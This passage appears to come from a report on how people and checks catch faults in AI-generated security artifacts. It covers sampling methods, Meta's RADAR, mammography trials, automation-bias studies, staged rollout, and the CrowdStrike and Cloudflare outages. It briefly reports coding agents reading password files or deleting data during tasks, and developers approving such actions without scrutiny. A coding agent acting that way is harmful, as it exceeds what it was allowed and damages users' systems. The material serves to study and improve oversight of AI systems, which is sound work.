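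They use the elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as increasingly preferred to older methods that estimate recall from a sample of all documents. Those methods need very large samples when few documents are relevant.

In Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent dispute over fans worn around the neck, the parties were "bitterly divided" about whether Deal Genius had produced all its relevant emails, according to the law firm Sidley. A court-appointed official had Deal Genius run an elusion test. According to the decision, published by FindLaw, the company sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two that were relevant. Scaled up, that implies about 490 relevant documents in the whole pile, with a 95% interval of about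 60 to 1,800.

An elusion test can still make recall look too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. Suppose reviewers accepted 5,000 documents and the discard pile holds another 490 relevant ones. Recall seems to be 5,000 out of 5,490, or 91%. But if 500 of the accepted documents were irrelevant and reviewers had wrongly rejected 600 relevant ones, the true figure is 4,500 out of 5,590, or about 80%. In the Deal Genius case, the discard pile included documents that reviewers had rejected, so the test could account for wrong rejections, though not wrong acceptances, as long as the people reading the sample judged better than the original reviewers.

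#### When attacks are too rare to sample

An elusion test works for lawyers because relevant documents are fairly common, but attacks in logs are usually rare. In the invented traffic from the first section, the rule missed ten malicious requests among the 999,010 it didn't flag. An analyst who read 3,000 of those requests would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the ten.

If one event in a million is malicious, a team would have to review about three million unflagged events, and find them all clean, to show that the malicious rate among unflagged events is no higher than one in a million. At one minute per event, an analyst working six hours a day would need over 30 years. The bound would also be almost useless, because it would hold even for a rule that had missed every attack.

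A team therefore has to plant emulated attacks, as in the tests on generated rules. It can then measure what share of malicious events go unflagged, rather than what share of unflagged events are malicious, and it needs far fewer samples to get a useful bound. If a rule catches all of 60 planted attacks, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate. Catching all of 300 lowers that bound to 1%.

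That bound covers only attacks like the planted ones. Real attackers choose their own methods, and nobody can randomly sample their future attacks. The 60 attacks also have to differ in ways that could affect whether the rule catches them, because 60 copies of one command with different file names may amount to a single test.

### Sending risky items to people

To catch faults, a team can score every artifact for risk and send the highest-scoring ones to experts. The best-documented large example is at Meta, where the average size of a code change rose by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that selects which changes can skip human review.

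RADAR uses a machine-learned score to predict how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the changes that cause incidents would still go unflagged.

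Nobody has shown that a score for detection rules could do as well. If one did, the riskiest 50 of each day's 500 rules would contain 15 of the 25 faulty ones. An expert who read 18 of those 50 would catch about five faulty rules a day, compared with about one if the 18 were chosen at random from all 500. But the other 450 rules would contain ten faulty ones that the expert would never see. An expert who instead read 13 from the risky group and five from the rest would still catch about four a day. After 60 working days, the expert would have read 300 rules from outside the risky group and found about seven faulty ones, which would show that the score was missing too many.

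#### RADAR's checks and results

The risk score is one of several gates, and the path depends on where a change comes from. Some programs make the same mechanical edit across many files, and Meta's engineers review the program once instead of reading each edit. Changes written by a language model go through three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting law.
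- The risk score must be low enough. By default a change must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its source has a good safety record.
- An AI reviewer must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A main source of automated changes is an AI tool that uses reusable sets of instructions, each for one kind of edit. Before RADAR can accept changes from a set, that set must have had no incidents and few reversals in the previous 60 days. Each set also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a short period, during which a person can still reject them. For code written by people, the default threshold is the safest 5%. Some of this code goes live at once and a person reviews it later, while some gets no human review.

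RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 (62%) into use. It handled as many as 25,000 in a day, which would take nearly 1,400 reviewers to read at 20 minutes per change. Meta's engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it handles the changes least likely to cause incidents. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 200,000 when people review them and one per 100,000 when RADAR does, while the remaining changes cause 50 per 100,000. RADAR would then have doubled the incidents among the changes it took, but its rate would still be a fiftieth of the rate for the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also say that experts reviewed all the incidents,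 and a footnote appears to mean that the experts judged that no human reviewer would have prevented them. That is reassuring, but the experts judged in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents.

Adams and colleagues also raised the cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and saw no sign of harm. However, they report one incident ratio for all 535,290 changes instead of separate ratios for before and after the cut-off was raised. Sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers would test for harm much better, but would use up some of the time that RADAR saves.

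Scores that predict incidents are also unsuited to security artifacts. A bad change to a live service often breaks something that users notice, but an exclusion can stop a detection rule from catching attacks without breaking anything. A score trained on incidents would probably rate that exclusion as very safe, since it is short and similar edits have never caused an outage. A team would have to train its score on missed attacks instead, but it would have few examples because most missed attacks go unnoticed.

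#### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used random assignment, which Meta's data lack. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) explains that in the AI group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

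The trial also measured what screening missed, by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
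| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in the rate of interval cancers could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. But that range excludes the 20% rise the researchers had set in advance as their limit, so fewer readings did not cause many more missed cancers.

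The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for low-risk scans, which is a much smaller step than dropping the only reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and that the trial used one AI system and one type of machine in one country.

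A team that tests a risk score only on faults its reviewers have already found could easily overrate it, as two studies of breast screening in Norway suggest. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its top score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Of the 26 cancers with the lowest score, 23 were interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of such a system put 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in the top group, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers there stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan, which would explain some of the gap.

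### Searching for rare items

A search can raise the proportion of rare faults among the items that people read. OpenAI uses a method called LASER to find conversations worth checking for safety problems. According to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, LASER combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and need little compute, with reasoning models. The full name, Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, suggests that the classifiers score numerical summaries of the conversations and that the search repeats, with each round guiding the next.

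OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely to contain problems. If one conversation in 1,000 has a problem, someone reading the flagged conversations would find one in about every 500, so a signal this weak helps only when something else also narrows the search. A security team could look for events that would match a detection rule if one condition were removed. Most of these events are harmless, but a slightly altered attack would be among them.

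A search finds items that resemble its starting point, so the share of bad items in its results can't be taken as the share in the whole batch. Importance sampling lets a team estimate the share in the whole batch. The team selects likely faults more often, records each item's chance of selection, and weights each fault it finds by one divided by that chance. A faulty rule with a 50% chance of selection counts as two, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the idea to harmful answers that a model gives so rarely that ordinary sampling would miss them. The method works only if every item has some chance of selection, so a team that never reads artifacts with low risk scores can't use it to learn how many of them are faulty.

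## How human reviewers fail when most outputs look right

When reviewers find no faults in a sample, the strength of that evidence depends on the share of faults they notice. Three separate effects can lower that share when most artifacts are sound.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, such as when an engineer deletes a sound rule because an AI reviewer flagged it as broken. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as when an engineer approves a broken rule because the AI reviewer reported nothing.

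Vigilance loss is the fading of attention during a long, monotonous task. In the classic experiments, people watch for brief signals and can't look again if their mind drifts and they miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A detection rule also stays available while a reviewer reads it, so these experiments apply more directly to watching a live stream of alerts than to reading rules.

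The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare. It happens even without automated advice.

These effects can occur together, but they need different remedies. Hiding an AI reviewer's verdict may reduce automation bias, but it doesn't make faults more common.

### Rare faults

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game, where players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

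Experts also miss more in their normal work when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in daily work than in the session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate in daily work at 30%.

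People may miss rare targets because they give up a search sooner when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked 60 people's attention as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering, so rarity and loss of attention may partly be the same problem.

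These miss rates don't carry over directly to security artifacts. A person searching an image looks for a known shape, usually for a few seconds, while someone reviewing a rule reasons about it for many minutes and may not know what the fault will look like. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, because a rule reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking.

Automated checks help less than they seem to if reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 500 rules in a day, 25 of them faulty, and misses 10% of the faulty ones. An average of 2.5 faulty rules get through. If automated checks remove 20 of the faulty rules first, only about 1% of the remaining rules are faulty. If the reviewer's miss rate then rises to 30%, an average of 1.5 faulty rules still get through. The checks remove 80% of the faults but reduce the number released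 by only 40%.

### Wrong advice in radiology

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that gives the clearest estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

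| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good deployed system's would be, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to wrong advice than of how often that advice would harm a patient.

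*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a larger difference between experts and novices. Nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI system had sometimes marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% when they could see the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

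People's motives also affect how readily they accept bad automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found this automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all had experts doing tasks from their own field. Experiments on paid online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily a security engineer would accept bad advice.

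### Security analysts who see an AI verdict

The most relevant experiment for security is a randomised trial at Microsoft, by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. It tested an AI agent that Microsoft sells for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the emails it called malicious first. A control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. (A third group had the agent's order but not its verdicts.)

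The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts and writing plausible reasons to match. In each queue, one malicious email was labeled harmless and one harmless email was labeled malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts had been told that the agent was right about 80% of the emails it called malicious and 95% of those it called harmless.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Called malicious by control group | Called malicious by analysts who saw the verdict |
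|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They did not simply accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious. The small differences in the first two rows could be chance, and the analysts who saw the verdicts spent more time on malicious emails.

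Did they become worse at recognising attacks, or just more reluctant to flag anything? Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher d′ means someone is better at telling the two kinds of email apart. For the emails the agent had cleared, d′ is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the analysts who saw the verdict. These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages, but they suggest that the analysts' ability hardly changed. They mostly became less willing to flag an email the agent had called harmless.

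That was partly reasonable, since 19 of the 20 emails the agent cleared were harmless. Among those 20, seeing the verdict led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks on average. By these numbers, showing the verdict on cleared emails does more harm than good only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is often true in security.

The working product doesn't show analysts the emails it clears. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But analysts who had seen a wrong clearance caught 54% of the attacks, and nobody would catch those attacks if the agent closed the cases itself. A team could save most of the review time and still look for missed attacks by running an elusion test, in which analysts check a random sample of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

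#### The gains from AI help

The same trial gives strong evidence that people can perform better with AI help than without it. When analysts read only the emails the agent called malicious, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their F1 score was 0.93, versus 0.53 for the control group. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, the analysts' F1 would still be 0.77, and their recall would not differ significantly from the control group's. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial also found more cancers with AI help while doing far fewer readings.

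Automation bias alone is no reason to take AI away from reviewers. A reviewer with AI help can make fewer errors overall than one without it, but miss more of the attacks that the AI misses.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, from 17 organisations. As they hand more work to language models, their main concern shifts from false alarms to attacks that people miss by relying on a model too much. Most valued models for tasks such as writing reports, but a majority rejected using them for core decisions such as detection. The interviews show that practitioners expect over-reliance to cause missed attacks, but they can't show how often this happens.

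### People checking generated code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found in an early experiment that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) mentions another experiment from that period, on code written in C, in which assistance led to only 10% more security bugs. Models have improved so much that neither result is much of a guide to the security of code written with AI today. But newer studies have again found a mismatch between confidence and correctness.

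In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the supplied checks in another third, and passed them despite a defect in the rest. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where such a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how confident they were would have done little to identify the bad approvals.

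Nearly everybody did some checking. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 tasks:

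| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks (74%) where they had evidence of it, and in 2 of the 36 (6%) where they did not. In five tasks they produced the evidence but misread it. More skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not. The tasks were small, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

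Reviewers can also miss errors in AI-written tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what a program should do. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, with similar confidence in both cases. A person who approves a generated test suite may therefore let through errors that the suite was meant to catch.

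An AI reviewer can also narrow where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. When they did, they kept 89% of the issues it listed and tended to comment on the same places in the code. They did not find a larger number of severe issues than developers working alone, and they saved no time. The model is old, and a better one would presumably flag more of the severe issues, but people might still neglect the code it didn't flag.

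A coding agent can do harm that reviewing its code won't reveal, such as reading a password file or deleting data while it works. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

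### What generated artifacts change

A common claim is that fluent explanations and tidy code lower a reviewer's guard. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes this claim about code, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews the medical evidence, calls the idea plausible and says that none of the studies it reviewed tested it directly. Kaufman and Murali found that plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Uniform style could also lower a reviewer's guard, because a clumsy line written by a person sometimes shows where they were unsure, while a model's output reads the same whether or not it is a guess. This also seems to be untested.

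The absence of a human author could help or hurt review. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, gave 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with varying labels. The engineers rated identical code as better and more secure when it was labeled as a senior author's. Without a human author, reviewers lose that misleading cue, but they also lose someone who can explain what the code is for. The prompt can partly replace that explanation. In Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues' *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 14 of 32 practitioners used the prompt during their reviews, some as a requirement to check the code against.

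Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code does not seem to make them more thorough. Butler and colleagues found that the label had no detectable effect on ratings. Khojah and colleagues tracked practitioners' eye movements as they read human-written code with parts falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for longer but did not scan them in more detail.

A long run of correct artifacts is probably the most serious problem. One AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview before their experiment, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that a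 single success can undo the effect of a failure.

Evidence from working projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects now leave fewer comments per thousand lines, on both AI-written and other changes. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. More discussion could mean closer scrutiny or code that was harder to understand, and neither measure shows how many faults reviewers missed.

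### Remedies

#### Planting known faults

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners by inserting a fake image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones.

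Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all had a T, raising the share with a T to 25%. After students answered on each added display, the researchers showed them where the T was. The students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, without raising more false alarms. In a later, harder search, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

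The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. Further tests suggested that planted targets help mainly by making people expect that kind of target more often, and that feedback alone does not explain the gain.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that sensitivity was no higher with planted cases than with two people screening each case.

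A security team could use mutation testing to create faults to plant, for example by removing the path condition from the Jira rule. It would need many kinds of fault, because a reviewer who keeps finding missing conditions may get no better at noticing a field name that the SIEM doesn't use. If three of the 18 rules an expert reads each day were planted, the expert would review only 15 real ones. The team would also have to make sure that no planted rule went into use.

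Even if planted faults did not make reviewers more alert, the team could use them to measure how much reviewers miss. An expert who catches 12 of 20 planted faults has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Collecting those 20 results would take about seven working days. The team could then use the estimate to correct the bounds it calculates from clean samples. The estimate holds only for faults about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

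Telling reviewers what they missed may help as well. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. However, they had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

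*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Bono's trial indirectly supports this, since analysts who never saw the agent's wrong clearances caught far more of the attacks.

People who answer before seeing advice can still change a right answer to a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public on a task in which they answered, saw advice and could answer again. Switches to wrong advice made up 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust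 was the main reason.

A team could keep the answer a reviewer gives first, without the AI's help, and look more closely wherever it disagrees with the AI, instead of letting the reviewer's second answer replace it. The reviewer has to do a full review unaided, so this suits a small sample or high-risk artifacts better than a whole day's output.

#### Smaller batches, breaks and rotation

These suggestions are popular but have little direct evidence to support them. In the closest laboratory test of smaller batches, people searched half of each display at a time. According to Becker and colleagues' review of earlier work, this did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate it, and showing them which areas they had not looked at made no difference. Studies of whether having two people search helps have had mixed results.

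Splitting one image is different from giving someone fewer rules to read, and shorter sessions could still help with fatigue. Breaks are also worth trying, given Dewis and colleagues' finding about wandering minds. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gives another reason to try them. It found that AI help with understanding code increased mental workload at every level of experience, because people had to manage the assistant as well as read the code. But a rested reviewer still faces a batch in which faults are rare, and rotating reviewers can bring in someone who doesn't know which logs the organisation collects.

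#### Asking for a test instead of approval

An approval shows only that a reviewer clicked a button, so a team can ask the reviewer for a test that would fail if the artifact had a particular fault, and then run it. For the Jira rule, a reviewer worried about encoded addresses might send the vulnerable page a request containing `%2e%2e%2f`. If the rule raises no alert, the reviewer has found a fault, and if it raises one, the team can keep the test for later versions.

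Dissanayake and colleagues' results support this, because participants who produced evidence that revealed the defect usually went on to fix it. This is only a correlation, and the participants who thought of the right test may also have been the better programmers. Requiring a test would not by itself make anyone think of refunds or encoded addresses, and a reviewer in a hurry could submit a trivial test, though mutation testing can catch some of these.

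Tests can also make review easier. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people judging AI-written code reported less mental effort when an assistant gave them tests to consider, perhaps because a specific input and output is easier to reason about than a whole program. A clearer display alone may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

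## Releasing in stages and checking after deployment

By watching a rule on live systems, a team can find crashes and false alarms that tests and reviews missed. Live traffic is larger and more varied than any test set, and customers' machines run combinations of software that no laboratory has. Deployment reveals a missed attack only if somebody launches the attack and the team finds out.

A careful team can go through four steps:

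| Step | Faults it can expose | Faults it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run the rule without acting on its alerts | False alarms on live traffic | Missed attacks |
| Release it to a few machines | Crashes, slowdowns and wrongly blocked users | Problems that occur only on other machines, and missed attacks |
| Withdraw it if a measurement passes a limit | Any fault that raises the measurement | A rule that never matches |
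| Replay known attacks on a schedule | Rules that no longer fire | Attacks in a form that nobody replays |

### Trial runs and gradual release

In a trial run, the system records every event that a new rule matches but raises no alert and blocks nothing. This can expose false alarms too rare to show up in a small test set. However, a rule that matches nothing during the trial may still be broken.

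Next, the team releases the rule to a small group of machines, often called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, called rings. It waits between rings to check for faults. How long it should wait depends on the type of fault, since a crash may appear within minutes, while a false alarm caused by the monthly payroll run can take a month to appear.

The team should set its limits for withdrawal before the release. For example, it could withdraw a rule that raises more than 50 alerts an hour, or one that coincides with 1% of a ring's machines going offline. The team can also set a minimum number of alerts for a rule that normally fires many times a day, because a day with none would be suspicious. A minimum doesn't help with a rule that normally fires once a year.

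Releasing many rules at once makes a crash harder to trace. If a team releases 500 generated rules together and machines start crashing, it can withdraw half the rules, see whether the crashes stop, and keep halving the group that could contain the bad rule. Finding one bad rule among 500 this way takes up to nine rounds.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its detection rules that crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). People and ordinary software, not AI, made the update.

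CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor on each machine. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's engineers write rules by filling in the fields of a template built into the sensor. The company sends the rules out separately so it can respond to new attacks without releasing a new version of the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that the company introduced in February 2024. It was for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values:

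```
template definition    field 1 ... field 20, field 21
sensor supplies        value 1 ... value 20
earlier rules          field 21 = anything
rule of 19 July        field 21 = a specific pattern
```

The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard (a pattern that accepts anything) in field 21. The sensor therefore never had to read the missing value, and the tests passed. The first four rules CrowdStrike released with this template also had a wildcard in that field and worked normally.

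One of the two rules in the July update had a specific pattern in field 21. An automatic validator passed the rule because both it and the template's definition had 21 fields, but the definition did not match the sensor. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

Mutation testing could have exposed this fault. If a tester had replaced the wildcard in field 21 with a specific pattern, the test machine would probably have crashed. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific pattern, checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and makes the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also tests every new rule instead of relying on a test of the template.

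CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the July rules because it trusted the validator, the template had passed a stress test in March, and the earlier rules had worked. But neither the stress test nor the earlier rules had exposed the missing value, so their success was not evidence that a rule needing that value would work.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own machines and then to early adopters, but it did not release rules in stages. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

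A trial run on every machine would not have prevented the outage. The update was itself meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the crash happened when the sensor evaluated the rule, before it could act on any match. Releasing the update first to one in every 1,000 of the affected machines would have limited the crashes to about 8,500 machines.

Releasing in stages limits the damage only if somebody notices the failure in time. A crashed machine can't report the crash, so the team has to watch for machines that stop connecting. CrowdStrike notes that sensor connections normally vary by about 1% from week to week. A loss of 0.1% of all machines would be hidden by that variation, but anyone watching the first ring separately would see nearly all of it go offline.

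CrowdStrike now releases rules to a canary and then to successive rings, waiting after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a requirement that the company's security partners also release product updates gradually and monitor the effects. But if the pattern in field 21 had merely been too narrow, every ring would have looked healthy, and the rule would have reached all customers while missing the attacks it was meant to catch.

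### Problems with withdrawal

Two outages at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, show what can go wrong when a team tries to contain a bad change. In the first, on 18 November 2025, ordinary software generated a faulty version of a file that Cloudflare uses to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes, too often for anyone to read every version. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software that read it could handle at most 200.

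Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software failed when it read the oversized file, and visitors saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away real people. If the older software had instead scored every request as likely human, bots would have got through and probably few people would have complained.

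Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. Each file went to the whole network at once, so updating the database in stages did not contain the fault, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and restoring a good file took about three hours.

The second outage came 17 days later. Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each web request its firewall inspects, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool that runs new firewall rules before their public release couldn't handle the increase. Engineers turned off the tool's test rules with a kill switch, which disables a rule quickly, and this change reached every server within seconds.

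The switch had worked several times on other rules, but nobody had used it on this type before. Using it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and for about 25 minutes the error disrupted customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. A team should therefore rehearse withdrawing each kind of artifact separately.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the repairs, which the company completed in 2026. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and the system withdraws them automatically if it detects problems. If software can't read a new file, it uses the last good one where possible. Otherwise, depending on the product, it either stops the traffic or lets it through with reduced checks. Cloudflare (2026) traces a February 2026 outage to part of this work, a change meant to replace a manual procedure with a safer automatic one.

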